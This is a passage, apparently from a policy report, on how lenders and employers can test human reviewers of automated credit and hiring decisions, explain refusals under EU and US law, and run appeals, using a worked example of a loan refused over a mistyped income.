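For the example lender, the third item might mean a screen that shows an officer the income figure behind a low score, next to the payslip it came from. For the fourth, the officer needs a button to approve the loan despite the score.

The article requires the provider to make all this possible, but does not require the overseers to catch any particular share of errors. A lender whose officers missed every wrongful refusal could still be using a system that complied. The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, but not for hiring or credit. Two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work.

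### What reviewers catch

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, students watched instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that flagged important events and some without. The aid was usually right but sometimes missed an event. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

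In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people could not do what the policies expected of them. Second, the policies made it easier to adopt a bad algorithm, because an agency could point to the human overseer as the safeguard and blame that person when something went wrong. Green proposed requiring an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

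Later experiments mostly support him. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and three colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview in 16 occupations. The CVs were matched for quality, and names and memberships signalled whether each candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants chose alone, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was either unbiased or favoured one group to varying degrees. People who worked alone or with an unbiased AI chose candidates of each race at equal rates. Those who worked with a biased AI favoured the same group it did, up to 90% of the time.

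Adding a person to the biased system therefore removed little of the bias, although the same people had shown none when they decided without it. Some participants also followed the recommendations after rating them as poor or unimportant. This is a problem for Article 14, which requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias. One intervention helped a little. People who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

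The participants were not recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, avoids the first weakness by giving lending and hiring decisions to 1,400 bank and personnel professionals in Germany and Italy. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

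Reviewers can also make a good system worse by overriding it too often. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. They reported in 2023 that 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 90% did worse, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

### When people and machines do better together

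In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

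In one task from this research, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they managed only 69%, because people overruled the AI when it was right. In another, people identified birds in photographs 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who know a task well can apparently tell when the AI is wrong. If that explanation is right, adding a reviewer to every case will do less good, and perhaps some harm, as the systems improve.

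It may be better to give people different work from the machine. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers studied people checking whether statements were true, a task close to moderating misinformation. They got the best results by using the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and a person's verdict where it was not. An AI assistant improved people's accuracy further, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence.

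The strongest real-world result comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, in which software rated the risk in each scan. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, whereas normally two read them all. The trial found 29% more cancers than standard screening with 44% less reading, and no significant rise in false alarms. Radiologists learn whether they were right because a biopsy follows, while a loan officer who confirms a wrongful refusal never finds out it was wrong.

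For the example lender, these results favour giving officers the system's lowest-confidence refusals, with the original documents, and showing the score last or not at all. But a dropped digit can produce a wrong refusal with high confidence, so a sample of the high-confidence refusals needs review too.

### Testing the reviewers before launch

The lender can measure what share of wrongful refusals its officers catch by planting some for them to review. The officers need to catch at least one in seven to bring the total from 70 a month down to the lender's limit of 60. For example, the lender could take 3,000 refusals that the system would have made on old applications and add 100 invented ones, each of an applicant who should have been approved but was refused because of a mistake. The mistakes should resemble real ones, such as a missing digit in an income or a debt that belongs to someone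 with a similar name. The officers know that the queue contains planted files but not which ones.

The officers have to find at least 21 of the 100 to show, at 95% confidence, that they catch more than one in seven. Finding 15 would be slightly more than one in seven, but chance could easily explain that result. Six officers at 25 files a day would need about 21 working days.

The result will probably overstate how well reviewers find errors in normal work, because people are worse at finding things that are rare. With the planted files, about one file in 18 contains an error, compared with about one in 43 normally. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. Airport security deals with this by continually inserting pictures of weapons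 into the X-ray images of real bags. The lender could keep planting a few files a week after launch.

The test also has to count sound refusals that officers wrongly reverse. If they reversed 2% of about 2,930 sound refusals, the lender would grant about 59 loans a month that its own rule forbids. If they also caught only 10 of the 70 errors, about 59 of their 69 reversals would be mistakes.

The lender can use the same files to test how workload affects review. An officer who reads 25 files in an eight-hour day has about 19 minutes for each. If one officer had to read all 150 of a day's refusals, each file would get about three minutes. The lender could try several speeds and see where the catch rate drops. A time log alone is weak evidence, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it. The lender should therefore also record whether the officer opened the payslip.

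It could also have half the officers write down their own decision before they see the score. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues found that steps like this reduced over-reliance on an AI more than explanations did, although participants liked them less.

An officer's authority to disagree with an automated decision depends partly on the paperwork involved. If confirming a refusal takes one click, while reversing it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, a busy officer will confirm. The lender could ask for a short reason in both cases. It should also check that officers' bonuses and targets don't depend on how many files they close or on losses from loans they approved against the score. The Citigroup trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings with a single command, and moderators and recruiters may have similar shortcuts.

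### What an override rate leaves out

Many organisations already record how often their staff override a system, and the figure is easy to collect. It depends on the quality of the system as well as on the reviewers, so a low figure does not necessarily mean that staff are rubber-stamping decisions, though regulators may read it that way. The table shows four ways a month of 3,000 proposed refusals could turn out.

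| | Wrongful refusals proposed | Wrongful refusals caught | Sound refusals reversed | Override rate | Wrongful refusals that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, careful officers | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive officers | 300 | 6 | 0 | 0.2% | 294 |
| Ordinary system, careful officers | 70 | 60 | 0 | 2% | 10 |
| Ordinary system, officers who override at random | 70 | 1 | 59 | 2% | 69 |

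An override rate of 0.2% is consistent with both no wrongful refusals and 294 of them. A higher rate is no better evidence, since officers who reverse decisions at random reach the same 2% as careful ones. To tell these cases apart, the lender has to know which refusals were wrong, either by planting errors or by having someone re-examine a sample.

This also weakens one item on Colorado's list of evidence. A decision against the output shows that the person deciding was able to disagree, but not that the disagreement was sensible. An employer worried about the presumption could ask recruiters to overrule the system occasionally, for the record. The override rate is more useful for comparing reviewers. If one officer in six reverses nothing while the others, with similar files, each reverse 2%, the lender should find out why.

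### Checklists or experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare two ways of checking whether a company meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether overseers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether a stop button exists. Or the company could run a study like the planted-error test, in which overseers work with the system for a set time and researchers count the errors they detect and correct.

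A checklist is quick and affordable for a small company, but an organisation can satisfy every item while its reviewers catch nothing. The bank professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study would presumably have met many of these items, yet they followed the discriminatory advice. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible.

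Langer and colleagues object to experiments mainly on practical grounds. A proper study takes money and expertise, and its results may not carry over to another setting. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. They suggest using the checklist first and running an experiment where it leaves doubt. Their paper is an argument and reports no trial of either method.

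A lender can answer the cost objection in part by running a smaller test. If the example lender mixed its 100 planted files with only 400 others, the test would take 20 officer-days. One file in five would then contain a planted error, so the officers would score better than in the full test. The small test is therefore most useful when the officers still miss most of the errors, because the lender can then reject the arrangement without running a longer test. It is still worth completing a checklist first, because there is no point in testing officers who lack the authority to approve a loan.

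The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has chosen recruitment for its coordinated action in 2027. In these yearly actions, authorities in many countries examine the same subject and pool their findings. They could ask employers either for training records and a written policy, or for the number of wrongly rejected candidates that their recruiters found in a test.

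## Explaining a decision so that it can be challenged

Reviewers will miss some errors. Even if the example lender keeps to its limit, it may wrongly refuse up to 60 people a month, and those people may be the only ones who can notice. To dispute a refusal, they need to know that the lender has made a decision, what part software played in it, which data it used, why it went against them, and where to object.

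The woman whose income lost a digit mainly needs to see the data. If the lender's letter gives only "insufficient income" as the reason, she may well believe it, because lenders do turn down people who earn 36,000. If the letter gives her recorded income as 3,600, she will see the mistake at once.

### What organisations have to tell people

| Law | When | What the organisation must explain |
|---|---|---|
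| GDPR, Article 15 | On request | The logic and consequences of a fully automated decision, with a copy of the person's data |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | On request | The credit assessment, including the logic and risks of any automated processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |
| US credit law | Within 30 days of a complete application, or on request if the lender's notice offers this | The main reasons for the refusal |
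| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Within 30 days of an adverse decision | The system's role and the person's rights |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | On request | How the system used the person's data, and what it produced |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | With each restriction | The facts, the rule or law broken, any use of automation, and how to appeal |

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give applicants their reasons for refusing credit, in an adverse action notice. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, both the wording and the purpose of the law require the stated reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator warned lenders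 that using a complex algorithm did not excuse vague reasons. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the underlying regulation still applies.

The notice does not have to mention that software made the decision or list the figures it used. A separate law lets applicants get a free copy of a credit report that counted against them and dispute any mistakes in it. This law would not help the woman with the car loan, because the mistake is in the lender's own database.

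Three EU laws give people overlapping rights to an explanation. The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, although since the SCHUFA ruling these can include a credit score that a lender relies on heavily. The Consumer Credit Directive right, which applies from 20 November 2026, is wider because the credit assessment only has to involve automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, but only where no other EU law already gives the same right, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. This right will probably start to matter on 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties for hiring and credit begin.

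Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers it. This is probably slightly too broad. A self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van for work is not a consumer, so the directive does not cover his loan, and the GDPR's right may not apply either if a loan officer makes the final decision.

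Article 86 should matter most in hiring, where a recruiter often makes the final choice from a ranked list. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, reads Article 86 as covering partly automated decisions as well as fully automated ones. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, points out that applicants lose the right to an explanation if a provider successfully claims the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks.

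All three EU rights apply only when the person makes a request. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for official guidelines telling companies to explain high-risk decisions without waiting for a request. BEUC also wants a company that declines to explain a decision to give its reasons for declining within a short, fixed time.

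Platforms already have to send an explanation, called a statement of reasons, whenever they restrict a post. It can be accurate and still omit the cause. In the Colombian cartoon case, a statement could have correctly cited Meta's rule on criminal organisations without revealing that a reviewer had put the cartoon in the wrong image bank.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

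The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it had to protect a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it weighted certain facts about her equally. It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the result the phone company had acted on.

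CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had told her enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert said she needed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

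The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was reached. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to tell CK, in terms she could follow, which of her data it had used and "the procedure and principles actually applied" to them. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one it had given the phone company.

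The Court held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The company cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's law, which generally denied access in such cases.

CK would find the Court's version easier to understand than the expert's list, but harder to verify. She could have used the formula and other people's scores to test whether the company's account was true. If she gets only a short plain-language description, she has to trust it or persuade an authority to check it. The dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and the ruling came more than five years after she first won in court.

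### One refusal explained three ways

Suppose the example lender's model adds up points. An applicant starts with 40, gains one for each 1,000 of yearly income, loses two for each 1,000 of debt and gains two for each year in the same job. The cut-off is 60 points, which corresponds to a 90% chance of repayment. The woman has debts of 5,000 and has been in her job for three years. With her true income of 36,000, she would score 72 and get the loan. With the recorded income of 3,600, she scores 39.6.

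Feature attribution divides a result among the factors that produced it. In a model that only adds up points, the lender can compare the woman's points for each factor with those of an average applicant, who scores 76 in this example.

| Factor | Her record | Average applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3,600 | 34,000 | −30.4 |
| Debt | 5,000 | 6,000 | +2 |
| Years in job | 3 | 7 | −8 |
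| Total | | | −36.4 |

The lender's letter would therefore give income as the main reason and time in her job as the second.

In more complex models the factors interact, so the effect of income might depend on debt. A popular method, SHAP, starts from average values and replaces them one at a time with the applicant's values. It does this in every possible order and averages the effect of each factor. Three factors can be ordered in six ways, but 20 can be ordered in more than two quintillion, so the software uses shortcuts or estimates. Another method, LIME, uses the model to score many slightly altered copies of the application and fits a simple formula to the results.

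A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the data that would have reversed the decision. This is close to what the Court suggested for CK. The usual aim is to find the smallest such change. If *x* is the woman's record, *x*′ an altered record and *f* the score, the software looks for the *x*′ that makes

Σ |*x*′ⱼ − *x*ⱼ| / *s*ⱼ

as small as possible while *f*(*x*′) is at least 60. The sum runs over the factors *j*, and *s*ⱼ is the typical spread of each factor among applicants, which puts money and years on a common scale.

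The woman needs another 20.4 points, which she could get with 20,400 more income or 10.2 more years in her job. If the typical spreads are 15,000 and eight years, the income change is 1.36 spreads and the job change is 1.28, so the software would report that she would have got the loan after 13.2 years in her job. This is true, but it would not lead her to the missing digit. If the spread for time in a job were seven years, the income change would be the smaller one. The lender would then tell her that she needed an income of 24,000, and she would know that something was wrong, because she earns more than that.

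Recourse is advice on what the person can do to get a different decision next time. The software solves a similar problem but considers only changes the person can make, which rules out becoming younger, and measures how difficult they would be for that person. The advice for the woman might be to pay off her debt, which adds ten points, and then stay in her job for another 5.2 years. This would be terrible advice, because recourse is calculated on the assumption that the decision was right, and she already qualifies for the loan.

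It works better for people whom the lender correctly refused. Suppose a man earns 22,000, owes 8,000 and has been in his job for six years, which gives him 58 points. If he pays off 1,000 of his debt, he reaches 60. But a model's factors are often linked in real life. If he moved to a job that paid 5,000 more, he would gain five points for income and lose 12 for time in his job. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss research that handles such links with a model of cause and effect.

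### Different methods, different reasons

The official commentary on the US credit rules lets lenders choose which reasons to give for a refusal by comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Suppose that, on average, those who only just passed earn 25,000, owe 4,000 and have been in their jobs for two years.

| Factor | The man's points compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
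|---|---|---|
| Income | −12 | −3 |
| Debt | −4 | −8 |
| Years in job | −2 | +8 |

The first comparison makes income the main reason for his refusal, and the second makes it debt. Both letters would be true, because he would have got the loan if either factor had matched the average used in its comparison. But a lender that didn't want to discuss one of its factors could choose the comparison that hid it.

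*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models built on credit card data from Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors of default kept fairly stable rankings, but the rankings of other variables changed a lot. The paper cautions lenders against relying on an unstable variable as a reason in an adverse action notice, even if it ranks near the top. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since different variables can lead two models to refuse the same person.

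Explanation methods can also agree closely. In *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a study of cloud security, LIME and SHAP picked the same three leading factors in 91.4% of 500 cases. Most disagreements arose when two factors had almost equal weight. A lender might see less agreement because its model and data would be different.

Researchers have tried to settle such disagreements by testing whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what the model did. But these tests can also give conflicting results. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a recent bankruptcy or a run of missed payments, and an applicant has both. A letter that names only the bankruptcy passes a test of sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone would lead to refusal. It fails a test of comprehensiveness, because the model would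 refuse the applicant even without the bankruptcy. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They applied their analysis to a US bank's proposed method of choosing reasons for its notices, and found that the legal setting justified some of the bank's choices but left others unresolved.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

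An explanation can faithfully describe what a model did even when the model was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine whether a person can identify a wrong decision by combining an explanation with common sense. They prove that popular explanation methods can reveal at most that the model made an error somewhere among similar cases.

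Suppose a lender tells a man that he would have got a loan with 1,000 less debt. He might reply that he and an applicant with 1,000 less debt are so alike that they should get the same answer. If he is right, the model has made a mistake, but the mistake could be approving the other applicant rather than refusing him. Sometimes the different answers are justified, as when a lender accepts someone aged 18 and refuses someone aged 17.

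LIME gives even weaker evidence. If it showed that asking for a larger loan would have raised the man's chances, most people would suspect a fault in the model. The model's estimates would probably be wrong for some applicants like him, but his refusal could still be correct. Nearly every model makes some such errors, so finding one does not oblige the lender to change its decision.

Górski is also sceptical, for legal reasons. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when companies formally comply with transparency rules but people learn nothing they can use. He argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification of the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive, for example, requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their finances. On his view, the example lender would have to show how many points it gave for years in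 the same job and why it was proper to give them. An earlier review, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), found that the available methods did not fully meet the needs of any area of European law it covered, especially on correctness.

Huang and Grote ask whether a person has enough evidence to trigger a review, which is a lower bar than overturning the decision. Explanations look more useful by that standard, and the man's complaint about near-identical applicants might be worth making. A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. If an applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has good grounds to demand a review, even if race was not the main reason for his rejection.

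An organisation is unlikely to volunteer a counterfactual that reveals discrimination. Many can be true of the same decision, so an employer can tell an applicant that more work experience would have changed the outcome and leave out that a different race would have too. Ruling out discrimination also takes many counterfactuals, because a model might show no bias by race or sex alone but still favour white men. Two protected traits must be checked separately and together, which makes three combinations, and five traits make 31. Models often do not use race or sex directly, so changing them would not alter the decision even if the model discriminated indirectly.

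Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own what-if questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The organisation would have to limit the number of questions, because an outsider with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data. Huang and Grote accept that their proposal would be expensive, and they have not tested it.

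### When reasons and accurate data are enough

The simplest reply to these criticisms is that many people need the main reasons for a decision and a chance to check the data, rather than an explanation of the model. Huang and Grote give the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded her debts wrongly. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to involve the wrong figure, but she could find the error immediately if the bank showed her the record. The same is true of the woman with the car loan.

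Freiesleben and colleagues also treat wrong data as one of three good grounds for overturning a decision. If the corrected data would change the result, a lender that trusts its own model has no reason to stand by the refusal. In their view, people should be able to see the data and run the model on corrected figures, and the GDPR arguably already gives them that right.

Their second ground is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers the software starts with. Suppose the lender trained 100 models that differed only in these choices, and 30 of them approved the man with 58 points. If the data justify approving him, 70 of the models are wrong, and if not, 30 are. So there is at least a 30% chance that a model trained this way would give him the wrong decision. This assumes his data are correct and the lender has no reason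 to prefer one of the models. This ground would not help the woman, because all 100 models would use 3,600 as her income.

The third ground for a challenge is new evidence. The man might have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, which the model can't take into account. Explaining the model wouldn't settle how much the contract should count, so a loan officer has to judge that.

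The reply does not cover errors that affect a whole group. If the model underrates all self-employed people, each of them could receive accurate reasons and check accurate data without discovering the fault. The lender can find it only by testing the system on many cases. But showing people their data is still an easy way to catch errors in a single file, and it does not depend on any of the disputed methods. The lender in the example could print the main figures in every refusal letter.

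### What to build before launch

The lender has to store the details of each refusal when it happens, because it may have corrected its database, retrained the model and moved the cut-off by the time the woman complains.

| What to store | In the woman's case |
|---|---|
| The data exactly as the model received them, and where they came from | An income of 3,600 from the database, and the payslip showing 36,000 |
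| The model version, in a form that still runs | The version that gave her 39.6 points |
| The cut-off and any other rules in force | 60 points |
| The reasons, and the comparison used to choose them | Income, then time in her job, compared with all applicants |
| The letter, and what any reviewer did | The wording she received, and whether an officer opened the payslip |

Storage is not a serious obstacle, since 10,000 applications a month at a megabyte each take up about ten gigabytes. The legal requirements are less straightforward. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, while US rules generally require lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a European lender has to choose a period and justify it.

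The reasons have to come from the whole decision rule, not just the model. Suppose the lender also automatically refuses anyone who has moved house in the past three months. Software that explains only the model would wrongly attribute the refusal to the applicant's income or debts, because the rule on moving is not part of the model. A language model that drafts the letters could cause a similar problem by giving a plausible reason that the system never used.

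The lender can check for this during shadow running. For each refusal, it replaces the factors named in the draft letter with the average values used for comparison and reruns the whole decision. For the woman, an income of 34,000 would bring her score to 70 and reverse the refusal, so the letter names a factor that mattered. If the system still refuses an applicant after the change, the letter may have left out a decisive factor.

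If the provider runs the model, the lender needs a contract that requires the provider to give reasons with each score and keep old versions of the model available. The lender should also test its records after launch. For example, each month it could take 20 refusals from a year earlier and try to reproduce the scores and reasons from what it stored. If a score comes out differently, the records are incomplete or wrong, and the lender could not reliably explain that refusal to the applicant.

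## Appeals, correction and repair

When the woman who applied for the car loan sees an income of 3,600 in her refusal letter, she knows what to dispute. Once she does, the lender has to give her a new decision. It should also check whether the same fault has affected anyone else, because correcting only her file leaves the fault in place.

### One appeal, step by step

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) set out an unusually complete appeal procedure. The rules adopted in November may differ in detail, but the draft is a useful model.

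The woman starts by filing her appeal. Under the draft, the lender must offer at least two ways to file, including an online one if it has a website. She must be able to file at any hour without opening a new account. She must also be able to say which information is wrong and attach evidence such as her payslip. The lender checks her identity for free and confirms receipt within 10 days.

The draft then requires the lender to suspend the decision "where possible". A bank that is closing someone's account can keep it open during the appeal, but a lender that has refused a loan has nothing to suspend. It can at most keep the application active and hold the interest rate it would have offered. A platform that restored every post on appeal would let spammers get theirs back simply by appealing. Suspension matters most to people who could lose something they already have, like the drivers whose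 accounts Uber deactivated.

Next, someone reviews the case afresh. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under whoever did. Managers may not steer the reviewer, and the reviewer may not use decision software, which removes the temptation to defer to the score.

The type of review depends on what went wrong. If the software malfunctioned, the lender can correct it and run the application again. If the software lacked important information, the reviewer considers the person's own evidence. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store card and she asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that her credit score was too low, and does not have to investigate further. A review like that could miss the false income in the car loan case. If the woman had asked for a review without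 noticing the error, the reviewer would have found that the software processed the figure of 3,600 correctly.

Within 45 days, the lender has to tell her whether the reviewer changed the decision, which factors the reviewer considered, and the reasons for the outcome. The reasons must address her evidence, not just describe how the system works.

The lender corrects her record and reruns the application, which now scores 72 points against a cut-off of 60, and offers her the loan. If she has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, the offer comes too late, and only money would make up for her loss. The draft requires the lender to reconsider the decision but not to compensate her.

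Finally, the reviewer records the cause, a digit lost between the payslip and the database, and passes it to the engineers. The lender should look for patterns in appeals before deciding them. The payslip fault described earlier produces about 17 wrongful refusals a day, so if the lender took the full 45 days to answer its first appeal, it would make more than 500 further wrongful refusals in the meantime. If it sorted appeals by the error people reported, it could spot the cluster in the first week.

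### Contestability by design

Most of these steps depend on things the lender has to build before launch. Researchers call this approach contestability by design. In January 2024, US officials, technology companies, academics and advocates met at a workshop to discuss how it could work in government decisions. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports the discussion and includes advice for agencies.

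A decision can go wrong in several ways. The data about a person may be false, or true but irrelevant. The training data may be biased, or the software may apply a rule that differs from the law. An official may misread a correct recommendation. A statistical model will make some errors even when everyone does everything right. A form that only lets people correct their data deals only with false data.

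Before it chooses the technology, the organisation therefore has to decide how people will challenge the system, and reject techniques that make challenges impossible. It must be able to reproduce an old decision from the same inputs. The software's criteria must not replace the legal ones. If the law grants a treatment for "medical necessity", a patient must be able to prove necessity with facts that the software did not use.

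The group's *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (2024) also calls for an "off-ramp", a way to abandon automation if people cannot challenge it effectively. Agencies should tell the public about a system before adopting it, so that advocates can object to a bad rule before it affects thousands of people. Contracts should prevent suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. Agencies should also stress test the appeal process with realistic cases.

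The example lender could run such a test cheaply by giving 50 volunteers an invented payslip and a refusal letter containing a wrong figure, and asking them to respond as they normally would. If 20 noticed the mistake and 15 of them managed to file an appeal, the process would correct at most 30% of such errors, however good the reviewers were.

| Step | What the lender needs before launch |
|---|---|
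| Filing | A link and a postal address in every refusal letter, and staff who read what arrives |
| Suspension | A way to keep an application open and hold the rate |
| Fresh review | An officer from outside the original team who can approve a loan, with access to the original documents |
| Outcome | The stored data, model version, cut-off and reasons |
| Remedy | A way to rerun one application, and a budget for compensation |
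| Fix to the system | A list of causes that reviewers use consistently, and a way to search past cases |

The workshop addressed its advice to government, which the US Constitution often requires to give people a hearing. Landau and colleagues wanted binding federal standards built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In a memo that April, the White House still told federal agencies to give people harmed by high-impact AI a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Neither document covers private lenders or employers.

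Marco Almada argued in 2019 that the GDPR's right to human intervention would mean little unless designers prepared for it from the start. In 2022 Kars Alfrink and three colleagues reviewed the research and listed five features of a contestable system: built-in safeguards, ways for people to influence a decision while it is being made, explanations of the system's behaviour, a way to request human review, and tools for outsiders to examine the system.

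Legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban pointed out in 2021 that a right to contest can be a vague standard, as in the GDPR, or a set of detailed rules, as in US law on credit card bills. Under the US rules, a bank must acknowledge a written dispute within 30 days, resolve it within 90, and not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Detailed rules give a person with no lawyer something definite to insist on, though they may fit unusual cases badly.

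There is less evidence on whether better-designed appeals satisfy the people who use them. In a 2020 experiment on social media appeals, Kristen Vaccaro and two colleagues found that none of the designs they tried made the platform's decisions seem fairer to users than offering no appeal did. But the experiment measured opinions, and an appeal can correct an error even if users resent it.

### The rights compared

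| Law | What a person can ask for | Main limits | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | To opt out of the automated decision, or to appeal to a person | Exceptions for some hiring and work uses; most loan application data is outside the law | Not compared here, because it varies by request |
| Colorado | Correction of data, and meaningful human review | No correction of scores or opinions; review only where commercially reasonable | 45 days in the August draft |
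| GDPR | Human intervention, and a chance to contest the decision | Fully automated decisions only | Normally one month |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Human intervention, and a review of the credit decision | Consumers only | No fixed period |
| US credit reporting law | Correction of a credit report | No right to a new decision from the lender | Usually 30 days |
| Digital Services Act | A complaint to the platform, and a ruling from an outside body | Small platforms are exempt; the outside ruling is not binding | Six months to complain; outside bodies normally have 90 days |

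California's two options are to opt out of the software, so that the business must decide the case another way, or to appeal by asking a person to overturn a decision already received. According to the National Law Review, a business that offers the opt-out must provide at least two ways to use it, but it can skip the opt-out if people already have a right to a human appeal. The exception for tools that assess job applicants also covers tools that allocate work or set pay, provided they do not unlawfully discriminate. When people ask how a business used the technology on them, the business has 10 business days to acknowledge the request and 45 days to answer, which may be extended by another 45.

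A business will often prefer to offer an appeal rather than an opt-out, because only people with a complaint use an appeal. If 5% of the 2,400 applicants for a typical pymetrics position opted out, the employer would have to assess 120 people by other means before knowing whether any of them had a complaint.

In Colorado, the woman could have her income corrected and the decision run again. A self-employed man whose data are accurate but whose score is unfairly low has no such right, because the Act does not require a company to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". He has to ask for human review, which the Act defines fairly strictly. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, be trained, know the system's limitations and main factors, and "not default to the system output".

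The company owes this review only if it is commercially reasonable, which weakens the right. In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed that a company relying on this limit should have to prove with specific evidence that review would not be commercially reasonable. The test would weigh the harm to the person and how reversible it is against the company's size, the cost of review and the supply of qualified reviewers. Review would be presumed reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. Denial of a car loan probably would not qualify for that presumption, but a lender with 10,000 applications a month would still struggle to show that it could not afford a reviewer.

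The Digital Services Act is the only one of these laws with both an internal appeal and a specialised outside one. For at least six months after a decision, platforms must accept complaints from people whose posts they restricted and people whose reports they rejected. They cannot decide these complaints by automated means alone. Users can also go to a dispute body certified by a national regulator without first complaining to the platform.

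### Cancelling trades

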